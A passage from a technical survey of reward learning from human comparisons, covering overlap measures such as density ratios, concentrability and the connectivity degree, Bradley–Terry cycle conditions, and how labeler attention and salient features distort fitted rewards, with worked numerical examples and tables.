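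Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose that when no further questions can be asked, one should choose the decision whose largest possible loss, over all rewards that fit the data, is smallest. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the decision at hand.

Suppose error-free choices between outcomes show only that the risky action's unknown prize $w$ is positive, and we know independently that $w$ is at most 20. The risky action is then worth between $-5$ and 5 on average, and the safe action is worth 0. Choosing either action outright could lose up to 5 compared with the better one, while tossing a coin between them loses at most 2.5 on average, so the uninformativeness is 2.5. A pessimistic rule that maximises the lowest plausible value would choose the safe action, which could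 lose up to 5. If we learned that $w$ is at least 10, the uninformativeness would drop to zero even though the reward would still be unknown, because the risky action would be at least as good as the safe one for every remaining value of $w$.

The approach can also return a single reward function. Lazzati and Metelli show that the best choice is a centre of the set, the point whose greatest distance to any member is smallest. This centre may lie outside the set, so the best choice may be a reward that the comparisons have ruled out.

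## Measuring overlap for a general class of reward functions

For a linear reward, the length $\|c\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ measures how well the comparisons cover a target direction $c$. Nonlinear rewards have no single equivalent, because how well a dataset covers a target depends on which reward functions we consider possible.

Suppose the reward depends only on a score $t$ between 0 and 1, such as a rating of how detailed a response is. Developers draw both responses in each pair independently and uniformly from those that score between 0 and 0.5. They want to know the reward difference between a response that scores 1 and one that scores 0.

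If the reward is linear in $t$, the squared score difference within a pair averages 1/24, so the squared length of the target direction is 24. Adding $t^2$ as a feature raises the squared length to 384, and adding $t^3$ raises it to 14,720. When rewards are small, the slope of the logistic curve is about 1/4, and the variance of the estimated difference is the squared length times $4/n$. The table gives the results for 10,000 comparisons. Its last column shows a 95% interval for the choice probability if the two responses are equally good.

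| Reward | Factor | Standard error | Interval for a true 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 24 | 0.10 | 45% to 55% |
| Quadratic | 384 | 0.39 | 32% to 68% |
| Cubic | 14,720 | 2.4 | 1% to 99% |
| Unrestricted | infinite | none | 0% to 100% |

The factor grows because polynomials can change quickly outside the range of the data. Legendre polynomials $L_k$, rescaled to scores from 0 to 0.5, are uncorrelated features for these responses. Degree $k$ adds $\tfrac12(2k+1)\big(L_k(3)-(-1)^k\big)^2$ to the factor. The 3 appears because a score of 1 is three times as far from the centre of the range as the edge is. $L_k(3)$ is 3, 13 and 63 for $k = 1, 2, 3$.

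Held-out comparisons from the same source would hardly reveal the problem. On pairs like the collected ones, the root-mean-square error in the reward difference is 0.020 for the linear model and 0.035 for the cubic one. Without any restriction on the reward, the target difference isn't identifiable, because no chain of compared pairs connects a response that scores 1 to one that scores 0.

### Density ratios

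The strictest measures of overlap make no assumption about the form of the reward. Positivity, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt it from causal inference, requires every prompt and pair of responses to have a positive probability of appearing in the data. If positivity holds and no unrecorded factor affects both the texts and the choices, the observed choice frequencies determine every reward difference.

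Positivity is easy to satisfy on paper. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every text up to its maximum length a positive probability, even if a particular text would not turn up in a billion years. A more useful quantity is the density ratio

$$\max_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the collected responses and $\pi$ is the policy we want to evaluate. In the polynomial example this ratio is infinite for a policy that writes responses with a score of 1, even though the linear model estimates their reward well.

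The ratio is small for some policies. If the starting model wrote the collected responses, best-of-$N$ selection from the same model has a ratio of at most $N$, because the chance that a given response is among $N$ samples is at most $N$ times its probability. The guarantee is much weaker for the optimal policy under the penalised objective. If the fitted rewards for a prompt span a range $R$, this policy can make a response up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable as the starting model does. With $R=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, this limit is about 485 million.

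Density ratios also compound over long responses. If a policy makes each token of a 500-token response 10% more probable, the whole response becomes about $5\times10^{20}$ times as probable.

Adding features has a similar effect. Suppose responses can have any of $d$ independent qualities, and each quality appears in half the collected responses. If the policy raises each quality's share from 50% to $p$, responses with all the qualities become $(2p)^d$ times as common. If this ratio must stay below 100, $p$ can reach 79% with 10 qualities but only 50.06% with 4,096. D'Amour and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result for studies that compare treated and untreated groups. Under a fixed limit on the density ratio, the groups must become more alike, on average over their measured characteristics, as the number of characteristics grows.

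The density ratio must be relative to the data, which need not come from the starting model. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) study what can happen when developers reuse comparisons of other models' responses. In one example, there are three possible responses with rewards between 0 and 1, and the data cover the best response well and a bad one poorly. Because the bad response may win its few comparisons by chance, direct preference optimization and several variants have at least a 10% probability of losing more than 0.15 in expected reward, however large the dataset is.

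In a second case from Rashidinejad and Tian, the starting model is already the best available policy, but the data cover its best response poorly. With at least the same probability, training makes the policy worse by more than 0.1. The penalty for departing from the starting model prevents neither failure, because a policy can stay close to that model and still favor responses that the data hardly cover.

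### Covering each step is not enough

When an agent acts over many steps, the density ratio of a whole trajectory can be enormous even if every action is common in the data. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) shows that a ratio of $C$ at each of $H$ steps can become $C^H$ for the trajectory. It also proves that covering each step separately does not guarantee learning from comparisons of trajectories, even when the reward is a sum of per-step rewards.

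A two-step task shows why. The agent first chooses $A$ or $A'$, then $B$ or $B'$. Half the recorded trajectories are $AB$ and half are $A'B'$, so each action appears in half the data. Suppose $A$ and $B'$ are each worth 1 and the other actions are worth 0. Both recorded trajectories then have a total reward of 1, and labelers prefer each equally often. They would do the same if $A'$ and $B$ were worth 1 and the other actions 0. The best policy is $AB'$ in the first case and $A'B$ in the second, and in at least one case any policy's expected reward is at least 1 below the best. If developers could observe the reward at each step, this dataset would be enough to find the best policy.

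Zhan and colleagues prove that when the trajectory ratio is at most $C$ and $N$ is large, every algorithm can lose on the order of $\sqrt{(C-1)/N}$ in the worst case. Their upper bound nearly matches this dependence on $C$ and $N$.

The data need not cover whole trajectories if labelers instead compare single actions by the total reward each would lead to under the best policy. The data then need to cover only the states that the best policy visits and the actions available there. Like the regret model, this approach requires labelers to judge long-run consequences correctly.

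### Overlap in latent features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a weaker condition, latent positivity, which applies to features of texts rather than to the texts themselves. They assume that latent features of the prompt and response determine the reward. Latent positivity requires every combination of prompt features and features of the two responses to have a positive probability. Under this condition, and without confounding, the choice probability for two new texts equals the average choice among recorded comparisons with the same features.

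Latent positivity is still demanding. Twenty yes-or-no qualities give about a million kinds of response and a trillion ordered pairs, and every pair must be possible in the data. Some combinations are naturally rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers are seldom succinct and that answers on professional topics are seldom informal. The condition is also stronger than necessary, as they acknowledge. In the polynomial example, no response scores above 0.5, so latent positivity fails, yet a linear reward is identifiable.

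In the experiment on truthfulness and instruction-following, accuracy on test pairs where the two qualities were negatively correlated fell by 6.7 points as their correlation in training rose from 0 to 0.9. Even when the training correlation was zero, accuracy was 4.8 points lower on these pairs than on pairs like the training ones, so poor overlap does not explain the whole gap. The negatively correlated pairs are probably harder because a response that is better in one quality tends to be worse in the other, which leaves a smaller difference in reward between the two responses.

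The linear analysis also doesn't fully explain the 6.7-point drop. For two standardized features with correlation $\rho$, the variance of the estimated difference between their weights is proportional to $1/(1-\rho)$. This variance rises by a factor of 2.5 as the correlation goes from 0 to 0.6, and by a factor of 4 from 0.6 to 0.9. But accuracy fell by 4.8 points over the first interval and only 1.9 over the second. The reward model had to learn both qualities from the text, so it may already have merged them at moderate correlations.

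Developers can check latent overlap before training if they have a list of features and a way to score them. They can count how often each combination occurs and write extra responses to fill the gaps, the kind of targeted collection Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend. They cannot confirm from these counts that the list is complete. If a model must learn the features from the comparisons, developers can check overlap only after training, and correlated qualities may then appear as a single feature.

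### The concentrability coefficient

Density ratios ignore what we know about the form of the reward. The concentrability coefficient of Zhan and colleagues uses this knowledge. Write $\Delta_r$ for the reward difference that a candidate reward $r$ gives to a pair of responses, and $\Delta^\star$ for the true difference. For a target policy $\pi$, a reference distribution $\nu$ and a class $\mathcal R$ of reward functions, the coefficient is

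$$C_\pi=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi,\nu}[\Delta^\star-\Delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[(\Delta^\star-\Delta_r)^2]}}\right\}.$$

The numerator is how much $r$ undervalues the target policy relative to the reference. The denominator is the error of $r$ on the collected comparisons. A large coefficient means some reward function fits the data well but greatly undervalues the target policy.

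If the class contains all linear functions of the features, $C_\pi$ equals the length $\|c\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, where $c$ is the difference in average features between $\pi$ and $\nu$. The coefficient for the polynomial example is therefore 4.9, 20 or 121, the square roots of the factors in the table. A smaller class can only lower the coefficient.

Zhan and colleagues show that if $\nu$ is the distribution of the second response in each pair, $C_\pi$ is at most the square root of the density ratio between $\pi$ and the distribution of the first. This can be a loose limit. If both responses come independently from $\mu$, an unrestricted class gives

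$$C_\pi=\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathbb E_\pi\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]-1\right)}$$

for a single prompt, which depends on the average ratio rather than the largest. For best-of-16 selection the average ratio is about 8.3 and the coefficient is 1.9, less than half the limit of 4.

Their algorithm extends pessimistic estimation to general rewards. It keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum, and picks the policy with the highest value relative to $\nu$ under the least favorable of these functions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's loss relative to the target policy is at most a constant times

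$$\frac{C_\pi}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the flattest slope of the link and $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class. For $d$ linear features, $\log\mathcal N$ is proportional to $d$ up to logarithms. For an unrestricted reward it can be infinite, so even the good overlap of best-of-16 selection doesn't make an unrestricted reward easy to learn.

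As in the linear case, the data only have to cover the target policy. If the target policy is the reference, the coefficient is zero, so the bound guarantees a policy at least as good as the reference. This is one reason Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution of collected responses as the reference. The search over policies and rewards is hard to do exactly, so they suggest an approximation that turns the limit on the log-likelihood into a penalty.

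The coefficient is hard to check in advance mainly because its formula contains the true reward. In the linear case the true reward cancels, because the difference between any two linear functions is another linear function. For a neural network, one could take the largest ratio over all pairs of functions in the class, but that ratio can be much larger than the coefficient for the true reward.

### The connectivity degree

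Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure that does not contain the true reward. For a class $\mathcal R$ of reward functions, their connectivity degree is

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2]}{\mathbb E_{\text{test}}[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2]},$$

where the infimum is over pairs of functions that disagree on the test distribution. If the collected and test pairs have the same distribution, $\lambda=1$. A value near zero means that two reward functions in the class nearly agree on every collected comparison but disagree on the test pairs. (For test pairs of independently drawn responses, Pukdee and colleagues also use a version with the variance of $f-g$ in the denominator, which doubles the value.)

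In the linear case, the connectivity degree is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ is the matrix of difference vectors for the test pairs. For a single test pair with difference vector $c$, it is $1/\|c\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, which is 1/24 for the linear reward in the polynomial example. When each response in a list has its own free score, the connectivity degree is proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, which also appears in the error bound of Luo and colleagues.

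Enlarging the class of reward functions can lower the degree of overlap but never raise it. In the polynomial example, if the test pairs have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the degree of overlap is 0.25 for linear rewards, 0.013 for quadratic ones and 0.0005 for cubic ones.

The connectivity degree is stricter than concentrability because it squares the error on each test pair before averaging. A reward function that overrates half of a policy's responses and underrates the other half may still give the policy the right average value, but it would rank many of the responses wrongly. The connectivity degree is therefore more relevant when the fitted reward is used to select individual responses.

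### What the connectivity degree guarantees

Pukdee and colleagues assume that the true reward is in the class and that all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted reward $\hat r$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta_{\hat r}-\Delta^\star)^2\big]\le\frac{C}{\lambda\gamma}\left(\mathfrak R_n+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic curve at $2B$, and $M=\log(1+e^{2B})$ is an upper bound on the loss for one comparison. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how well reward differences from the class can fit random labels on $n$ comparisons.

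The proof first bounds how much the expected loss of $\hat r$ can exceed that of the true reward. This bound depends on $\mathfrak R_n$ because a flexible class can fit noise. As in the linear case, the curvature of the loss then gives a bound on the squared error for pairs like the collected ones. Dividing that bound by $\lambda$ gives a bound on the squared error for the test pairs.

The bound is loose in its dependence on $n$. The squared error shrinks at best as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the error itself takes 16 times as much data, compared with only 4 times for a linear model with well-covered features.

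When the true reward is outside the class, low connectivity also magnifies the misfit. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error in choice probability that the best function in the class makes on the collected pairs. The bound then gains two terms, one proportional to $(\varepsilon/\gamma)^2/\lambda$ and the other equal to the squared error of that function on the test pairs. With $\varepsilon$ equal to one percentage point, $\gamma$ about 1/4 and $\lambda$ equal to the cubic model's 0.0005, the first term allows a reward error of about 1.8, ignoring constants.

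Good connectivity does not guarantee accurate rankings, because the reward gaps also matter. The fitted reward ranks a pair correctly if its error is smaller than the true gap, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. If $E$ is the mean squared error on test pairs, then for any $k>0$

$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ P(|\Delta^\star|\ge k)-\frac{E}{k^2}.$$

Suppose 90% of test pairs have a gap of at least 1 and $E=0.1$. Taking $k=1$ gives an accuracy of at least 80%. If every gap were half as large and the error stayed the same, $k=0.5$ would guarantee an accuracy of only 50%.

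### Synthetic tests

Pukdee and colleagues tested these predictions on 16 items that served as both prompts and responses, each described by 128 random numbers. A small neural network generated the true scores, between $-1$ and 1, and a second network with the same architecture learned from simulated comparisons. The researchers weighted all pairs equally when measuring accuracy.

One test kept the ranking of the responses but spaced their scores evenly, so that no two were very close. Accuracy rose substantially when there were few comparisons, especially on the pairs whose original scores were closest. The improvement shrank with more data.

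Another test varied how often the losing responses had high or low scores, and adjusted the winning responses to keep the true reward the same. The estimated connectivity degree was highest when winners were mildly skewed towards high scores and losers mildly towards low ones. It was more than 100 times lower when losers were strongly skewed towards low scores, and more than 600 times lower when they were strongly skewed towards high ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but was not always good when connectivity was high. This fits the definition of connectivity, which depends on the worst pair of functions in the class, whether or not either resembles the true reward.

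Pukdee and colleagues then chose the distribution of losing responses to maximise connectivity. Accuracy improved when the reward gaps were large, but when they were small, the labels were too noisy for better connectivity to help. The design used the true reward, which developers do not have.

For neural networks, Pukdee and colleagues estimate the degree of overlap, $\lambda$, by training two networks to agree on the collected pairs and disagree on the test pairs. This gives an upper limit on $\lambda$ and can overstate overlap, since a better search might find two networks with a lower ratio. Repeated runs agreed within about 10% over the middle range of designs, but at the two extremes the standard deviation was 44% and 96% of the mean.

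### Four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also computed connectivity for four real datasets. They trained a linear head on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each dataset, and averaged the results over five runs. The test pairs all came from UltraFeedback, with new labels from another reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity ($\times10^{-4}$) | Accuracy |
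|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets may have low connectivity to the test pairs because they emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP has the highest connectivity but is 3.8 points less accurate than UltraFeedback. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this difference in accuracy to margins, which are smallest for SHP and largest for UltraFeedback.

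This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The margins in the table come from the fitted rewards, whereas the theorem concerns the true reward on the test pairs. A fitted margin also depends on how strongly training limits the size of the weights. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, yet its accuracy is slightly higher. With only four datasets, such differences have many possible explanations, including that the labels reflect different preferences. If the labelers of a safety dataset favour refusals that are ranked lower in the test labels, no measure computed from features alone will detect the disagreement.

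The absolute values are also puzzling. UltraFeedback has a connectivity degree of 0.0009 to its own test distribution, although unlimited data from matching distributions would give 1. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but sampling noise is probably part of it, because with 4,096 features the smallest eigenvalue is very sensitive to chance. If the features were normally distributed and the test matrix were known exactly, 10,000 comparisons would give about $(1-\sqrt{0.41})^2$, or 0.13. Noise in the test matrix or features with heavier tails would lower this further. The values are therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for judging whether any one is adequate.

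### A trade-off when developers select the winners

Larger margins and better connectivity can require different data. Some developers sample $N$ responses, treat the best as the winner, and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses a simplified version in which the losing response is an independent draw. The Bradley–Terry fit then converges to the log of the ratio of a response's probability among winners to its probability among losers. For a response that beats a share $q$ of the starting model's responses, this is approximately $(N-1)\log q$ plus a constant.

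The reward gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is thus about 1.8 for $N=4$ and 8.8 for $N=16$. Developers can widen the gaps by sampling more candidates, without changing labelers' preferences. But fewer comparisons then involve two mediocre responses. The winner falls in the lower half of the distribution 1 time in 16 for $N=4$ and 1 time in 65,536 for $N=16$.

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a large $N$ suits developers who have few labels, because the wider margins make the ranking easier to learn. A smaller $N$ is often better when labels are plentiful. When the order of two responses matters, they also suggest sampling more responses of intermediate quality, because the fitted gap between the two grows with the share of responses that lie between them.

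### When worst-case measures are too strict

The connectivity degree can be zero even if the comparisons determine the true reward. In the earlier example, labelers like extra words only beyond an unknown threshold. If no collected answer exceeds 60 words, thresholds of 100 and 200 words both imply an even split for every comparison. They imply different preferences between longer answers, so the connectivity degree for a test with longer answers is zero.

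Suppose the true threshold is 30 words and the collected lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 60. The comparisons then identify the threshold, and hence the reward of a 500-word answer. If thresholds up to 200 words are possible, the concentrability coefficient for that answer relative to a 20-word answer is about 12. Once we use the data to rule out thresholds far from 30, the relevant ratio falls to about 1.4. Connectivity does not reflect this because it does not depend on the true reward, whereas concentrability does reflect it, but we cannot compute the coefficient without knowing the threshold.

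The good result also depends on the reward continuing to rise at the same rate beyond 60 words, which these comparisons cannot test.

### Choosing queries one at a time

The eluder dimension in Chen and colleagues' bound, roughly the number of comparisons that can still surprise the learner, concerns queries chosen one at a time. Formally, a pair is independent of earlier pairs at accuracy $\varepsilon$ if two functions in the class satisfy

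$$\sum_i(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2(z_i)\le\varepsilon^2 \quad\text{but}\quad |\Delta_f-\Delta_g|(z)>\varepsilon,$$

where the $z_i$ are the earlier pairs and $z$ is the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is independent of those before it, at a common accuracy no finer than the one of interest.

For $d$ linear features, the eluder dimension is proportional to $d$ up to logarithmic factors. A cubic reward in one score has few such features, so its eluder dimension is small, even though the fixed dataset in the polynomial example covers the target poorly. A learner who can choose the queries can ask labelers to compare a response that scores 1 with one that scores 0. With 10,000 such comparisons, the standard error is 0.02, whichever of the polynomial models is correct.

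The eluder dimension depends on the reward class and the available queries, not on a collected dataset or a target policy. Developers can therefore analyse it before collecting data, but can't use it to judge the data they have. For neural networks it is often too large to be useful. A single ReLU unit can be zero outside a small region of the feature space, and the number of separate such regions grows exponentially with the number of features. In the worst case, the learner must search them one by one.

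### Extrapolating with smoothness or additivity

If overlap fails, an assumption about how the reward behaves outside the data can still bound the reward difference. In the polynomial example, the comparisons identify $r(0.5)-r(0)$. If the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of score, the unknown part, $r(1)-r(0.5)$, lies between $-L/2$ and $L/2$. With $L=2$ this range is $-1$ to $1$, so a choice probability that would be 50% without the unknown part could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. More comparisons of low-scoring responses would not narrow this range.

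Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) derive limits of this kind for evaluating a new policy from records of an old one, where outcomes are observed directly. Comparison data first require a known link function to convert choice probabilities into reward differences. In either case, the data can show that $L$ is too small if the reward changes faster than $L$ allows somewhere in the covered range, but they cannot show that $L$ is large enough outside that range.

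If the reward is additive, comparisons can exactly identify the relative reward of a combination of features that never appears in the data. Suppose the data contain plain, detailed and polite answers, but none that are both detailed and polite. If the reward is the sum of a function of detail and a function of politeness, both possibly nonlinear, then the advantage of a detailed and polite answer over a plain one is the advantage of detail plus the advantage of politeness. The comparisons therefore determine this advantage, even though the density ratio for the missing combination is infinite.

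Dong and Ma (2022) prove a result of this type for sums of arbitrary functions of separate features. The result requires each feature on its own to have a similar distribution in training and testing. As in the linear model, the training features also must not be too strongly correlated, or we cannot separate their effects using the comparisons.

Additivity fails when the value of one feature depends on another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that summaries should probably be more concise than creative writing. Comparisons of summaries are then a poor guide to how concise a story should be. Testing for such an interaction requires some data on the missing combination of features.

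### Checking overlap before training

Every measure except the eluder dimension involves the responses or policy we want to evaluate, but the final policy does not exist before training. Developers can use a substitute, such as best-of-$N$ samples from the starting model or responses from an earlier system that went through similar training. The accuracy of the check depends on how closely the substitute resembles the final policy. If reinforcement learning leads to much longer answers than best-of-$N$ does, a check on best-of-$N$ samples will overstate the overlap.

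| Measure | What it requires | What developers can check before training |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | Response probabilities under the data source and the final policy | The ratio for a substitute policy, if both probabilities are available |
| Latent positivity | All features that affect the reward | Combinations of the features they have listed |
| Concentrability | The true reward and a target policy | The linear case, for a substitute policy |
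| Connectivity degree | A reward class and test pairs | The exact value for linear rewards, an upper limit for networks |
| Eluder dimension | A reward class and the possible queries | Its size, which does not depend on the dataset |

The connectivity degree of a linear head is the easiest of these to use, because it needs only features and unlabeled responses. Pukdee and colleagues propose it as a proxy for richer classes. If the richer class contains the linear functions, its connectivity can't be higher, so a low value for the linear head means the richer class also has low connectivity. A high value doesn't guarantee that the richer class has high connectivity, which falls from 0.25 to 0.0005 in the polynomial example.

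To allow for sampling noise, developers could split the collected pairs in half and compute the degree of overlap of one half relative to the other. With unlimited data this value would be 1, so any shortfall shows how much noise alone lowers the estimate at that sample size. They could then compare this value with the degree of overlap relative to an equally large sample of substitute responses. If the second value is far lower, the direction with the smallest eigenvalue shows which difference between responses the comparisons cover worst. Developers can then collect pairs that vary in that direction before paying for more labels of the old kind.

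## Choices that depend on the pair and on attention

So far the reward function could take any shape, but each choice depended only on the rewards of the two responses. Real labelers may also judge a response differently depending on what it is paired with. Two long technical answers may prompt a labeler to check facts, while a long answer next to a short one draws attention to length. If the pair affects what labelers notice or how carefully they read, there may be no reward function that explains their choices. If there is none, a larger network or more comparisons would not help.

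### When a Bradley–Terry reward exists

For two responses $i$ and $j$ to the same prompt, let $\ell_{ij}$ be the log odds that labelers choose $i$ over $j$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\ell_{ij}=r_i-r_j$. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that such rewards exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of the comparison graph:

$$\ell_{i_1i_2}+\ell_{i_2i_3}+\dots+\ell_{i_Ki_1}=0.$$

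If rewards exist, each one is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is zero. For the converse, we can give one response a reward of zero and define every other reward as the sum of the log odds along a path to that response. If two paths gave different sums, following one path out and the other back would trace a cycle with a nonzero sum. The rewards therefore don't depend on the path, and they reproduce the log odds on every edge.

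In the earlier 60–70–80 example, the log odds around the cycle sum to $0.41+0.85-1.39=-0.13$, so no Bradley–Terry reward fits, although a reward with a different link could fit. But if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward fits under any increasing link that gives equal rewards a 50% chance.

Small departures are hard to detect. Distinguishing the sum of $-0.13$ from zero at two standard errors would take about 3,400 comparisons of each pair. If the responses formed a cycle, each beating the next two thirds of the time, 13 comparisons of each pair would be enough. A dataset with only one pair per prompt contains no cycles, so some reward always fits it, and the fit is not evidence that labelers choose by reward.

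Pukdee and colleagues state the condition in terms of the recorded winners and losers. A Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if there is a positive function $h$ such that, for every pair in the data,

$$\frac{P(x,\ y\text{ won},\ y'\text{ lost})}{P(x,\ y'\text{ won},\ y\text{ lost})}=\frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}.$$

The reward is then $\log h$. Multiplying these ratios around a cycle gives 1, which is the cycle condition again.

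They also show that the condition holds whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are statistically independent. This happens by design if developers generate good responses with one system and bad responses with another. Suppose response A makes up half the winners and a fifth of the losers, while response B makes up three tenths of each. The odds of A beating B are then $(0.5\times0.3)/(0.3\times0.2)$, or 2.5, so A wins 71% of their comparisons. Such data satisfy the cycle condition whatever people prefer, because the reward describes the two systems. Conversely, independent winners and losers can reproduce the choice probabilities of any Bradley–Terry model, though human comparisons need not have been produced that way.

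### What the fit converges to when there is no reward

Developers can fit a Bradley–Terry model whether or not the condition holds. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fit minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\Big[D\big(p(y,y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the true choice probability and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice. The average runs over pairs in proportion to how often labelers compared them. If a reward exists in the class, the minimum is zero and the frequencies don't affect the solution on the compared pairs. Otherwise the frequencies decide which pairs the model fits well, as they do when the link is wrong.

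Suppose each response has its own free score and labelers compare all pairs equally often. Setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero shows that every response's predicted number of wins must match its actual number. A response's predicted wins increase with its score, so the fit ranks responses by their average win rate. It can therefore rank a response that narrowly beats every rival below one that narrowly loses to it but beats weak rivals easily.

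### Salient features and the other options

Bower and Balzano (2020) model labelers who weigh only the features that stand out in a given pair. Suppose three responses have the following scores, each feature has a weight of 0.5, and labelers notice only the feature on which the two responses in a pair differ most.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 |
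| B | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Each response has a total reward of 2.5, so labelers who weighed every attribute would be indifferent. But accuracy stands out between A and B, so labelers choose B 82% of the time. Clarity gives C the same advantage over B, and politeness gives A the same advantage over C. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though the weights never change.

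If we know which features labelers notice in each pair, the model is still a logistic regression, but with each difference vector $z$ replaced by a vector $\tilde z$ that has zeros for the unnoticed features. The weights are identifiable exactly when the vectors $\tilde z$ span the feature space. When labelers notice one feature at a time, every feature must therefore stand out in at least one pair. If all the collected pairs differ more in length than in accuracy, the choices do not determine the weight on accuracy, however much accuracy varies, and the matrix $\Sigma$ computed from the original difference vectors would wrongly suggest good overlap.

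Bower and Balzano assume that the rule for which features stand out is known. Without such a rule, an even split between an accurate and an inaccurate answer could mean either that labelers don't care about accuracy or that they didn't notice the difference.

The other options on display can also influence a choice. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) give each ordered pair of options a number $u_{ik}$, the effect of option $k$'s presence on the appeal of option $i$. When labelers choose from a set $S$, option $i$ wins with probability proportional to

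$$\exp\Big(\sum_{k\in S,\ k\neq i}u_{ik}\Big).$$

In a two-way comparison, the log odds of $i$ over $j$ are $u_{ij}-u_{ji}$. Pairwise comparisons therefore determine only these differences, and some choice of $u$ fits any set of pairwise probabilities. With four responses, the model has twelve values of $u$, but adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the choice probabilities, so there are eleven unknowns. The six pairs give six equations, which leaves five unknowns undetermined.

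Choices among three options supply the missing equations. Adding $k$ to the pair $i,j$ changes the log odds of $i$ over $j$ by $u_{ik}-u_{jk}$, so comparing the choices with and without $k$ reveals this difference. Data on every pair and every triple therefore determine every $u_{ij}$ up to one common constant, which affects no choice. Rankings of several responses could provide such evidence. However, splitting them into pairs to fit a reward, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, assumes that the other responses on the screen don't affect each comparison.

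### Attention that varies from pair to pair

Xing's model concerns how carefully labelers evaluate a pair, whichever features they look at. Let $\Delta$ be the reward difference that labelers would report after considering all the relevant information. The log odds of their actual choice are

$$\ell=\eta+\beta\Delta,\qquad \beta\ge0.$$

The multiplier $\beta$ represents attention, and the default $\eta$ represents any tendency that does not grow with the reward difference, such as favouring the response on the left or a familiar format.

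The form comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which a labeler gains from choosing the better response but loses $\kappa$ units of payoff for each unit of information that the choice reflects. The optimal log odds equal a default plus the payoff difference divided by $\kappa$, so $\beta=1/\kappa$. The default comes from how often the labeler would choose each option, averaged over all the evidence that might turn up. Xing derives this formula for a given state of the evidence and treats the general version as a modelling assumption.

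A choice rate near 50% is then ambiguous. If one medical answer is slightly clearer than another, the reward difference might be 0.2 and attention 1. If one answer contains a dangerous dosage error that few labelers spot, the difference might be 4 and attention 0.05. In both cases, labelers choose the better answer 55% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both pairs a reward difference of 0.2.

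Equal attention on all pairs only changes the scale of the reward, but unequal attention usually violates the cycle condition. Defaults can satisfy the condition and still distort the reward. If labelers favour a familiar format by the same amount in every pair, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and assigns reward to the format. Passing a cycle test therefore doesn't show that the fitted reward is the one we want.

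### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Xing constructs a case in which labelers prefer the better response in every pair, but the fitted model ranks the responses wrongly. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. Labelers compare the three pairs equally often, but pay much more attention when comparing B with C. The table uses one of the scales for which Xing reports the wrong ranking.

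| Comparison | True reward gap | Attention | Actual choice | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

With C's reward set to zero, the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. B's reward is higher because B beats C so often that it wins 64% of its comparisons overall, while A wins 60%. Best-of-$N$ selection with this reward would choose B over A, even if the reward were fitted to unlimited data.

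The mistake depends on how often labelers compare each pair. If they compared A with B more than about 1.4 times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would rank A first. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, more comparisons of A with B would only make the estimates more precise.

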